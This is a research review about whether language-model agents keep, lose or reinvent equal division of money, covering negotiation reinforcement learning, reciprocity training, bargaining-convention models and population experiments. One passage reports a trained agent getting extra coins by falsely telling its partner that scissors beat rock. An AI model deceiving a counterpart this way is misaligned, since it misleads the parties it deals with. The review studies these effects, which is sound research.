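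Deleting examples of equal division from the pretraining data has two drawbacks. A filter would miss many of them, because halving appears in so many kinds of text, including recipes and arithmetic exercises. And a model that had never read about equal division could still arrive at it through symmetry alone.

Rewriting the text would avoid the second problem. In the altered scenes, whoever speaks first might always take 60 per cent, and the other party would accept this as normal. A model would never derive that rule from symmetry, so if two models trained on this text then split $100 into $60 and $40, they could only have learned to do so from it.

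The base models would also need carefully designed prompts. Shapira and colleagues found that base models gave about 90 per cent of their probability to the permitted answers when the prompt ended with a partly completed form, but less than 10 per cent when it didn't. Without such a form, a base model might fail to divide the money equally only because the prompt hadn't made the task clear.

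## Does training agents to earn more weaken equal division?

Besides training a model as an assistant, a developer can let it bargain and reward it for the money it makes. That reward doesn't favour equal splits, so the model should keep splitting equally only where doing so earns it more.

In training, an agent negotiates the same sale several times, and the attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The developer scores each attempt by the agent's profit and subtracts the average score. The developer then adjusts the model slightly, making it more likely to write what it wrote in the above-average attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. The developer repeats this with thousands of sales.

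Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller's cost is $40. The buyer pays $82, $70 and $52 in three attempts and gets no deal in a fourth. Its shares of the surplus are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4. Training slightly reinforces the equal split at $70, which is 0.1 above average, but reinforces the $52 deal four times as strongly because it is 0.4 above. If the seller had refused $52, the average would have been 0.2 and the equal split would have been the furthest above it. What the buyer learns therefore depends heavily on which deals its training partner refuses.

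### What does a buyer learn from a seller that never changes?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to earn more when bargaining with a seller. Both started as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, but only the buyer learned. They haggled over 802 products from Amazon price records, with 512 negotiations in each of about 60 training steps. The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus if it made a deal, 0 if it ended without one, and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

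On 128 new products, training raised the buyer's average share in completed deals from 24 to 84 per cent. The trained buyer also completed 92 per cent of the possible deals, compared with 73 per cent before training. The split strongly favoured the seller before training, so there was no equal division for training to weaken. The buyer's average share passed half during training but didn't settle there. Prompts to bargain aggressively have had much weaker effects.

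Training changed the buyer's opening offers most visibly. For a bottle of cologne, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so a price of $39.62 would have split the surplus equally. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer raised its offer straight to $56, which left it with no surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and bought the cologne for $30, which gave it 79 per cent of the surplus.

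In the first 12 steps of training, the buyer's opening offers fell quickly and its share rose. By about step 20 it was opening so low that the seller often walked away, and deals became rarer. The buyer then raised its opening offers somewhat. After step 30 it lowered them again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to better persuasion, since the conversations grew longer. But the conversations would also have grown longer if the buyer had only learned how long it could hold out against this particular seller.

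Liu and colleagues tested how far the buyer's skill carried over to sellers it hadn't bargained with before. The table shows the buyer's average percentage share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training seller | 24 | 84 | 44 |
| The same model, told to beg | 15 | 70 | 42 |
| The same model, told to insult the buyer | 5 | 50 | 14 |
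| The same model, told to refuse almost everything | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 41 | 18 |

The trained buyer did better than the others against every seller, but its share ranged from 13 to 84 per cent. It had learned to press for more, and the seller's resistance determined the final price. Against GPT-5.4, training for profit made the division more equal, because the untrained buyer had been giving nearly everything away. The buyer's exact share in that pairing is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also report an average reward of 0.41, although a quarter of the negotiations ended without a deal and should have earned nothing. If that reward is right, the buyer's share of completed deals was about 54 per cent. The share was fairly close to half in either case, but not because of a commitment to equal division.

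Sellers can learn similar tactics. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller trained to earn profit learned to open with a high price and probe several buyers to find the one who would pay most.

### Does the extra profit come out of the other side's share?

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. The two sides want opposite things on some terms, such as price. On others, one side may care much more than the other, so both can gain by trading concessions, unlike when they haggle over price alone. The reward was the seller's own result, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. The buyers were two OpenAI models in training, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in testing.

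Most of the two largest sellers' gains came from the buyer. In deals that the seller closed both before and after training, the buyer's loss was 88 per cent of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter seller and 93 per cent for the 31-billion one. Tabacof and Joglekar then tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The buyer's loss fell to 55 and 48 per cent of the seller's gain, respectively, and the combined result of both sides rose. So the same reward can lead sellers to gain mainly by taking from the buyer or partly by making better trades. However, they trained each seller only once, and another run might come out differently.

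These sellers also learned to open with demands. The largest one named specific terms in its first message in 26 per cent of negotiations before training, and in almost all of them after training at the higher rate. Its opening terms would have been worth 0.76 to it, but it settled for about 0.14 less.

Rewarding profit can also leave an agent's share no higher than before. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen3 models, first to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then through reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share in most conditions, and reinforcement learning returned it to about its original level.

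Taking a smaller share was more profitable for the larger model as a seller. After imitation, it closed only 49 per cent of the possible deals with GPT-4.1. Sellers trained by imitation averaged at most 68 per cent of the surplus in any price range, so this one can have earned no more than about a third of the available surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it took 40 per cent of the surplus but closed 99 per cent of the possible deals, so it earned about 40 per cent of the available surplus overall.

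The smaller model's results as a buyer need another explanation. After imitation, it closed 70 per cent of the possible deals and got 41 per cent of the surplus in them, or about 28 per cent overall. Reinforcement learning cut its share in closed deals to 20 per cent, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every possible deal. Profit accounted for at most 1 of the 2.5 points in its reward, and the rest came from using the software correctly and making consistent offers. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the results to the profit score, which was zero for both walking away and accepting a loss and so favoured closing deals. That can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues' buyer also earned nothing for walking away from a possible deal. The other parts of the reward, or the tougher opponent, may have mattered more.

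Human feedback can also push towards larger shares. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), 180 people compared pairs of negotiations between models and judged which was better. Their answers determined the weights of the three parts of a score for buyers: the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the price fell from the seller's first demand, and how closely the goods matched what the buyer wanted. The three weights were nearly equal.

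Suppose the buyer would pay up to $500, the seller's cost is $400 and the first demand is $550. A price of $450 splits the surplus equally and scores 0.50 on the first part and 0.67 on the second. At $425, the scores are 0.75 and 0.83. The score keeps rising as the price falls, and the seller's share doesn't count toward it.

Oh and colleagues used this score in prompts rather than for reinforcement learning. When six newer models bargained over several goods at once, the average score rose from 1.54 to 1.79, and the share of completed deals rose from 92 to 96 per cent. In a separate test, a small OpenAI model imitated the negotiations that people had preferred. Its share of completed deals rose from 65 to 93 per cent with several goods on offer, but it barely improved with a single good. People who rate a buyer's performance evidently reward different things from people who rate an assistant's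 politeness, so human feedback doesn't necessarily teach a model to share.

### What happens when both agents learn?

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) let both sides learn in two games of dividing items. Unlike a fixed partner, each agent could therefore learn to resist the other. In Split No-Comm, two agents claim hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to an agent, and both agents know all the values. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins after exchanging one message each. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand gets 10 points per coin while the other gets 1.

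If the two claims for an item add up to ten or less, each agent gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, the game scales both down in proportion, so an agent that claims x while the other claims y gets

10x/(x + y).

Suppose the other agent claims 5. An agent that also claims 5 gets 5 items, but one that claims 10 gets 100/15, or about 6.7, and leaves the other with 3.3. Claiming 10 gets the most items in that round whatever the other agent claims. In the Nash demand game, claims of 5 and 10 would leave both agents with nothing, so the best reply to 5 is 5. An agent that learns to overclaim in the first game has learned that game's rules, which doesn't show that it rejects fairness in general.

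If two agents both claim all ten coins, they get five each, so greed leads to an equal split. This split is wasteful because each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and only 1 point to the other. The two agents get 50 and 5 points, whereas the agent with the winning hand would have got 100 by taking all the coins. Each agent gets the winning hand about equally often. Over two rounds in which each wins once, greedy agents earn 55 points each, while agents that let the winner take everything earn 100 each.

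Ordinary reinforcement learning led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to the greedy result in both games, and any cooperative habits they had from earlier training did not last. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other honestly which hand they held, then claimed all the coins. They averaged 27.5 points per round, exactly the score expected for two greedy agents.

Piche and colleagues' alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes which moves the training reinforces. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than usual. Ordinary training for agent 1 weights its action in round t by its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

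A₁(t) + β · A₂(t) · H(t),

where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, H(t) is the sum of agent 1's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more, and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has been doing well, H(t) is positive and the training also reinforces actions that help the other agent. If agent 1 has been doing badly, H(t) is negative and the training reinforces actions that hurt the other agent. The result is reciprocity. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, but not once the agents are in use.

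In Split No-Comm, agents trained this way averaged 110 points per round with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents and a possible 127.5. They also nearly matched an agent that always claimed everything, scoring 82 points to its 86.5. Against the same agent, a script that always cooperated scored 68 points to the agent's 142.

These agents, however, share because the other side can retaliate, not because they are committed to fairness. Against the script that always cooperated, they took 134 points and left it 103. The method is also unreliable, since two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. When agents in Split No-Comm didn't practice against older versions of themselves, their score fell back to about that of greedy agents.

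In Trust-and-Split, the reciprocal agents moved away from halving the coins. They claimed close to ten with the winning hand and close to none with the losing one, so each round was very unequal, but the totals evened out over time. The untrained agents buying wood, stone and gold rarely managed this kind of turn-taking.

The training partner affected an agent's strategy even when only the agent was learning. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to get extra coins, sometimes by falsely telling the model that scissors beat rock. The same kind of agent learned to cooperate when trained against a reciprocal partner, because no other strategy earned more.

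### Can learners reach half without any human data?

A language model always has some human habits before it is trained to earn more, so simpler programs provide a cleaner test. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two programs played the ultimatum game with each other for around 100 million rounds. The programs were not trained on text and couldn't see or copy anyone's strategy. A proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent, and a responder chose one of the same figures as the minimum it would accept.

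Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every option, given what both players did in the previous round. It nearly always picks the option with the highest score and occasionally tries one at random. After each round, it updates the score of the option it used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score available next).

A small α means the program changes its scores slowly and so retains past experience. A large γ means it gives future payoffs a lot of weight.

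With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the programs mostly offered half and demanded half. With a small γ, they settled on the low offer. With a large α, fair play was unstable even when γ was large. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study in which players adjusted their offers and minimums up or down instead of choosing from three fixed options. Long memory and concern for the future generally favoured fairness there too.

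A rough calculation shows why the future matters. Suppose the roles are fixed and the proposer has been offering 30 per cent. A responder that holds out for half loses 30 once. If the proposer then gives in, the responder gains an extra 20 in every later round, which is worth

20γ/(1 − γ)

today. With γ at 0.9 this is 180, so holding out is clearly worthwhile. With γ at 0.1 it is only about 2. The break-even point is 0.6. If the low offer is 45 per cent instead of 30, holding out costs 45 and gains 5 a round, which at a γ of 0.9 is also worth 45. In the simulations, the programs chose 45 and 50 about equally often in that case.

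So repeated refusal can produce equal offers without imitation or any dislike of inequality. But it is less clear that the programs favoured half because it was equal, since it was also the middle option on the menu. While proposers are still choosing at random, a responder's minimum of 80 per cent is met a third of the time, one of 50 two thirds of the time, and one of 30 always. High minimums therefore died out early, leaving half as the most that a responder could successfully demand. Offering the programs 40, 60 and 80 per cent would show whether they would settle just as readily on 60.

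A developer could also reward equality directly, but would have to combine that with a reward for making deals. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave similar programs a bonus whenever both players' payoffs were equal. Equal offers rose from about 85 per cent of the total to nearly all. With a moderate bonus, many responders lowered the minimum they would accept to 30 per cent, because proposers were offering half regardless. When the bonus was the only reward, responders often demanded 80 per cent and got nothing, since zero for both sides is also equal.

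### Which partners and rules make half pay?

Training for profit weakens equal division when the partner accepts less than half and can't learn to refuse, as with Liu and colleagues' seller. It also does so when overclaiming carries no risk, as in Piche and colleagues' games, although two greedy agents there still end up with equal quantities. Equal division can return without imitation when the same parties keep meeting, can refuse or retaliate, and care enough about later rounds to accept the immediate loss from refusing.

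In the Nash demand game, an agent trained only for profit learns to claim whatever its training partner leaves, which need not be half. A language model that has absorbed the equal split from human text could therefore pass it on to a profit-seeking agent that was never trained on text about sharing, by insisting on half.

None of these studies trained two language models together in that game. If researchers gave two copies different roles, such as buyer and seller, the pair could learn a 70–30 split as profitably as an equal one. Comparing pairs that start as language models with pairs that start as untrained programs would show whether the human habit still determines which of the profitable splits they learn.

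## Does repeated dealing among agents keep, change or replace the convention?

A language-model agent that reads a record of its past deals before the next one can change how it bargains without being retrained. If many such agents deal with each other repeatedly, they could keep an equal split they learned from human text, or their shared experience could lead them to some other rule.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a population of language models plays the Nash demand game with changing partners. Affonso had models play it for up to ten rounds and Potter and colleagues for five, but each model faced the same opponent throughout, so no convention could spread through a group. Economists have studied groups with changing partners, but with much simpler agents, so their results are only predictions about language models. The predictions are specific enough to test.

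### How does equal division sustain itself?

In 1993 the economist Peyton Young published a model of bargainers who learn from precedent. Axtell, Epstein and Young simplified it and simulated it on a computer in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000). Agents meet in random pairs and play the Nash demand game for 100 units, but they can demand only 30, 50 or 70. The table shows what an agent earns.

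| Agent's demand | Opponent demands 30 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and expects the next one to behave like them. Let l, m and h be the fractions of remembered demands that were for 30, 50 and 70. The agent expects to earn 30 by demanding 30, 50(l + m) by demanding 50, and 70l by demanding 70. It usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, but occasionally picks one at random.

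If every agent remembers only demands of 50, demanding 50 earns 50, demanding 30 earns 30 and demanding 70 earns nothing. Every agent therefore demands 50, which adds more 50s to their memories and keeps the division equal, even though no agent has a preference for fairness.

The group can also get stuck in a wasteful mixture. Suppose 3/7 of the agents demand 30 and 4/7 demand 70. An agent demanding 70 succeeds three times in seven and averages 30, the same as an agent demanding 30. An agent that tried 50 would average only about 21, because it would still get nothing from agents demanding 70 and would get 50 rather than 70 from those demanding 30. In about a third of pairs, both agents demand 70 and get nothing. In nearly a fifth, both demand 30 and leave 40 unclaimed. Agents average 30, compared with 50 under equal division.

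Equal division is harder to dislodge than this mixture. An agent that remembers mostly 50s will switch to demanding 30 only if 70s make up more than 40 per cent of its memory. In the mixture, an agent whose memory matches the group will switch to 50 once 50s replace 70s in about 17 per cent of its memory. Random demands can therefore tip the group towards equal division more easily than away from it. Axtell and colleagues show that, in the very long run, the group will spend most of its time near equal division if memories are long, the group is large and random demands are rare.

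However, ten agents that each remember 18 encounters take about a million periods on average to get from the mixture to equal division. Axtell and colleagues point out that people never have that many dealings. Software agents might, but their operators would probably replace the model or clear its memory first.

### Is half always the most durable division?

Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, uses property in marriage to explain why moderate divisions tend to last. In his example, a couple must agree whether the man owns everything, the woman owns everything, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the other spouse gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each. If they propose different arrangements, both get nothing.

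Suppose joint ownership is the norm. A man gains by insisting on sole ownership, which would give him 5 instead of 3, only if more than 3/8 of women would agree to it. Now suppose men usually own everything. A woman gains by insisting on joint ownership if more than 1/4 of men would agree to it. It takes fewer deviations to overturn the unequal norm because women get only 1 under it and so have little to lose.

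But the most durable division can be unequal. In Young's 1993 model, it is close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains in satisfaction. If each side's satisfaction rises in proportion to its money, each gets half. If one side's satisfaction rises only with the square root of its money, the solution for splitting $100 maximises √x · (100 − x), where x is that side's share in dollars, and that side gets a third.

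The long-run division also depends on why agents depart from the norm. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, show that the division is more equal than the Nash solution when agents deviate deliberately to get more for themselves. For language models, the outcome would therefore depend on whether they depart from an equal split by mistake or to get a larger share.

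Human conventions for dividing things vary from place to place. Anagnou and Salge cite Young's account of sharecropping, in which a landowner and a labourer divide the harvest. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even ones with similar soil and rainfall.

### How can a meaningless label make division unequal?

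Axtell and colleagues also labelled half of their agents dark and half light. The labels were unrelated to ability, but agents remembered dark and light opponents separately and could treat them differently. In one run with 100 agents, equal division prevailed within each group after 225 periods, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who demanded 30 in return. Each group had formed its expectations from chance early encounters. After that, a light agent that demanded 50 from a dark one would usually get nothing.

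In another run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light ones, who fell into the wasteful mixture when they dealt with each other. Equal division between and within the groups is again the most likely state in the very long run. But the agents escaped these class-like states so rarely that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to measure how long an escape takes, even with ten agents of each type.

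Agents working for different firms could have labels of this kind, such as the name of their language model or its developer. Suppose one developer's agents always demand 70 and other agents can recognise them. The model predicts that the others will learn to demand 30 from them, however few of these agents there are. If nobody could recognise them, agents used to equal division would start demanding 30 only when they met a demand of 70 in more than 40 per cent of their encounters.

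A less greedy group could have an effect with fewer members. If some agents demanded 60 and others couldn't recognise them, the others would do better to demand 40 from everyone once more than a fifth of their encounters were with agents demanding 60. The new division still wouldn't be stable, because two agents demanding 40 would leave 20 unclaimed whenever they met. A label would solve that problem by letting agents concede only to those that insist on 60.

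### What would a shared leaning towards half do?

Agents in these models usually start without a convention, but language models might bring one from their training. Given the payoffs, even a weak leaning toward equal division could be enough to establish it. If just over a fifth of the agents begin by demanding 50 and the rest split evenly between 30 and 70, demanding 50 already earns the most on average. As agents learn this, more of them demand 50, including those that did not start with the habit.

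However, a group with no initial leaning could also settle on half. If everyone starts by choosing at random among the three demands, demanding 50 earns about 33 on average, demanding 30 earns 30 and demanding 70 earns about 23. Settling on half therefore would not show that a population of language models had imported a human convention. Comparing the population's first demands with its later ones would be more informative.

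*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) studies the role of initial preferences by changing how the agents learn. Each agent keeps a running score of what each of its own demands has earned, instead of remembering what its opponents demanded, and favours the demand with the highest score. Agents that started with a preference for 50 or 30 mostly kept it. Weisbuch concludes that the model shows how an existing bias strengthens and persists, rather than how classes emerge from nothing.

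Weisbuch's groups could also settle on a state in which everyone demands 30 and 40 units go to nobody. Demanding 30 always succeeds, and each success reinforces it. Agents that remembered their opponents' demands would abandon this state, because the best reply to 30 is 70. Models that ask for too little in the Nash demand game, as Anthropic's did in Affonso's study, could therefore stay cautious permanently if they learn only from their own earnings, but they should notice that they can ask for more if they track what others demand.

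Researchers could test how strongly models hold to an equal split by starting some populations with a record of 50–50 deals and others with a record of 70–30 deals between two labelled groups. Both divisions should last if experience decides what the models do, but the 70–30 populations should drift back towards half if the habit from training is stronger. Anagnou and Salge propose a related test for any supposed norm, in which the same system is run many times to see whether it can settle on different outcomes. If every run ended at half regardless of its early encounters, they wouldn't count the result as a norm, because the group had no real alternative.

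### Can groups of language models form a convention at all?

Agents can form a convention through repeated dealing when nothing is at stake except agreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters, but the prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group.

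With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all agents in a group were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, an older model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters. Ashery and colleagues report that the results also held for models without fine-tuning, so agents don't need training as assistants to form a convention.

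Language models also seem to agree faster than the simple agents in the classical version of this game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, every language model that reached agreement did so in fewer encounters than the simple agents' median of 2,076. The fastest needed about 1/28 as many. One small Qwen model failed to reach agreement in one of its three runs.

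When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose any letter of the alphabet, individual agents strongly preferred A before their first encounter, and the groups always settled on A, as theory predicts when agents share a preference. If models have a similar preference for equal splits when they divide money, groups could settle on them just as reliably.

Groups also developed preferences that their members didn't show alone. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 51 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups of these agents tended to settle on M. The bias came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had picked M and then Q, failing to match its partner both times, picked M next 85 per cent of the time. When the failed picks were Q and then M, the agent returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This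 asymmetry spread through the group as agents met partners with more experience.

This is a reason to be cautious about predicting group behavior from one-shot experiments on dividing money. A model that offers half when it has no history might react differently to a refused demand of 50 than to a refused demand of 60. Many such reactions could lead a group to a division that no model's one-shot answer would have suggested.

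### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the group's convention. Among language models, the necessary share ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. A single agent out of 48 could move a Llama 3 group from the letter it favoured less to the one it favoured more. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

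*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports an illustrative run in which six committed agents out of 24 converted the whole group in 162 encounters. Their share of the group matches the human figure of 25 per cent, but this is one run of one model.

If language models favour an equal split, these results suggest that a group would be easy to move back to it and hard to move away from it. But agents in a naming game all have the same goal, and they lose nothing by using Q instead of M. In bargaining, an agent that moves from demanding 50 to demanding 30 loses 20 every time it meets an agent that would have accepted an equal split. The percentages from naming games therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many greedy agents it would take to overturn equal division.

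### What do memory and network shape change?

In practice, agents may deal mainly with a few regular partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game on each of eight fixed networks, in which every agent had three neighbours. Agents could remember their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, linked any two agents through short chains of neighbours. The other four, which they call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer chains.

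In both kinds of network, more rival letters stayed in use when agents had longer memories. In the decentralised networks, agents with a memory of two matched their partners 99.6 per cent of the time by the end, compared with 85 per cent for those with a memory of ten. Remembering old encounters seems to have kept agents using letters that their neighbours had dropped.

The centralised networks kept more rival letters than the decentralised networks at every memory length. With a memory of ten, the centralised networks settled after about 190 encounters, compared with 615 in the decentralised ones, but into pockets that used different letters. Agents linking pockets matched their partners less often than agents inside a pocket.

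For dividing money, this suggests that one network could contain several local conventions, as the Indian villages did. One firm's agents might always split equally with each other while another firm's agents use a 60–40 rule, and agents that deal with both groups would have the most failed deals. Conflict over shares could change this, because the side that gets 40 has a reason to try the equal split.

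Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with fictitious play, which is essentially how Axtell and colleagues' agents learn, and with reinforcement learning, which is closer to Weisbuch's model. Fictitious play described the choices better at every memory length, so Axtell and colleagues' model may be the better guide to language models. Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini made the same choice as Gemini about 95 and 94 per cent of the time, so groups of mixed models might learn in much the same way. But these agents were playing a naming game, where the best reply is to copy the partner. In the Nash demand game, a model has to calculate the best reply, and it may not do so.

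### Does generosity survive when it costs something?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a group whose members could gain by being selfish. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, the donor can give up some of its units, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The same two agents never meet again, but donors can see how the recipient has treated others. After the 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. This repeats for ten generations.

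The agents' goal was to finish with as many units as possible. A group does best if everyone gives, but each agent can gain more by receiving without giving. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Over the generations, Claude agents used increasingly elaborate strategies to punish agents that didn't give, while GPT-4o agents' strategies became less trusting. Groups of the same model also differed from run to run.

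All three models were trained on a great deal of text about human generosity, but that didn't guarantee that generosity would last. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The donor game also differs from dividing a fixed sum, because the recipient gets two units for each unit given away. A group that learns to give more in this game has learned to create value, which doesn't show that its members would divide $100 equally.

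Competition may not explain the rise and fall in giving either. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that strategies could also have drifted because models rewrote them in each generation. In their own experiment, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their written instructions, and when one went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions took its place. To separate the effects of competition and rewriting, they included groups in which agents dropped out at random.

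In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each word fragment an agent produced, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because agents with brief answers survived and brief answers were usually wrong. In the groups where agents were replaced at random, accuracy ended at 67 per cent. The agents never learned how the market paid them, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

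In the same way, principals could change how agents divide money by keeping the agents that earn the most and copying their instructions. Whether this favours equal division depends on the other agents in the market. An agent instructed to demand 70% earns almost nothing if most opponents demand half, so principals would drop it. If most opponents demand 30%, the same agent earns more than the others, and principals would copy its instructions.

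### What happens to offers when responders can refuse?

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated ultimatum game as a small part of Light Society, a project that simulates human populations with language models. Each agent received a profile based on a real survey response, with details such as age, country and income. The 300 pairs of agents each divided 100 units per round for ten rounds.

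When the agents played only once, the average offer was 41, close to the human average. In the ten-round game, it started at 40 but fell to 26.9 by the last round. Responders refused more often in the middle of the game, peaking at 19 per cent of offers in the seventh round. By the end they refused only about 2 per cent, although proposers were keeping about 73 units on average.

Responders punished low offers, but this didn't bring offers back to their starting level. Zheng and colleagues' learning programs reached equal offers because responders held out for half, whereas the Light Society responders gave in. Refusing makes less sense near the end of a ten-round game, when few rounds remain for a better offer to make up for the loss. But that can't explain why proposers didn't offer more in earlier rounds if they expected resistance.

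Guan and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with experiments on people who play repeatedly. The direction of change sometimes matches. But in Roth and colleagues' experiments in four cities, the most common offer was still at least 40 per cent after ten rounds, although those players changed partners. The fall to 26.9 looks large by comparison.

This is the clearest sign in these studies that experience can move language models away from near-equal offers. But the models were playing human characters, and an agent working for a firm might react differently. It's also unclear from the average whether most proposers had moved to offers of about 27, as they would have under a new convention.

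### Do working agents invent other rules for sharing?

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents each had 25 minutes to rebuild a computer program, but they could run and test code only on one shared machine. Before each turn on it, they bid credits for a place in the queue, argued for the place they wanted and could send each other private messages. Each then voted on the order and length of every turn. The prompt included an instruction to base the decision mainly on the bids.

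The agents also often appealed to other rules. The table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds in which other language models, acting as judges, found each of four kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Shortest job first | Earliest deadline first | Returning favours | Forming coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 30 | 13 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
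| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Shortest job first was more common than earliest deadline first in all eight models tested. Running the shortest job first is an efficient way to share a machine. If one job takes 2 minutes and another takes 10, the average wait is 1 minute when the short one runs first and 5 minutes when the long one does. Both rules are standard in computer science, so the agents probably learned them from human text too. They may have replaced one human convention with another that suited the task better.

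Kumar and colleagues' list of 21 behaviours has no category for giving everyone equal time, so their results can't show whether the agents considered an equal split and rejected it, or used it without anyone counting it.

Some rules were arbitrary enough to be conventions in Lewis's sense. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because every agent could apply that rule without discussion. Another agent later cited it as the group's established rule. Like the labels in Axtell and colleagues' model, a task number can determine who gets the machine even though it is unrelated to who needs it most.

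The newer, larger models also kept track of favours. Some agents gave up a better place in the queue to honour an earlier deal, and some pairs agreed to take turns at the front, which Yao and colleagues' agents rarely did. Memory may explain part of the difference. When Kumar and colleagues limited GLM-5.3's memory to one round, the judges found no returned favours or coalitions. Even with memory, some of these arrangements later broke down into bidding wars.

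Taking turns can be equal for the two agents involved and still be unfair to everyone else. In 2 to 6 per cent of rounds, agents based on three of the models favoured a coalition partner over another agent with a similar claim to the machine. Similarly, Axtell and colleagues' dark agents split equally with each other but took 70 from everyone else.
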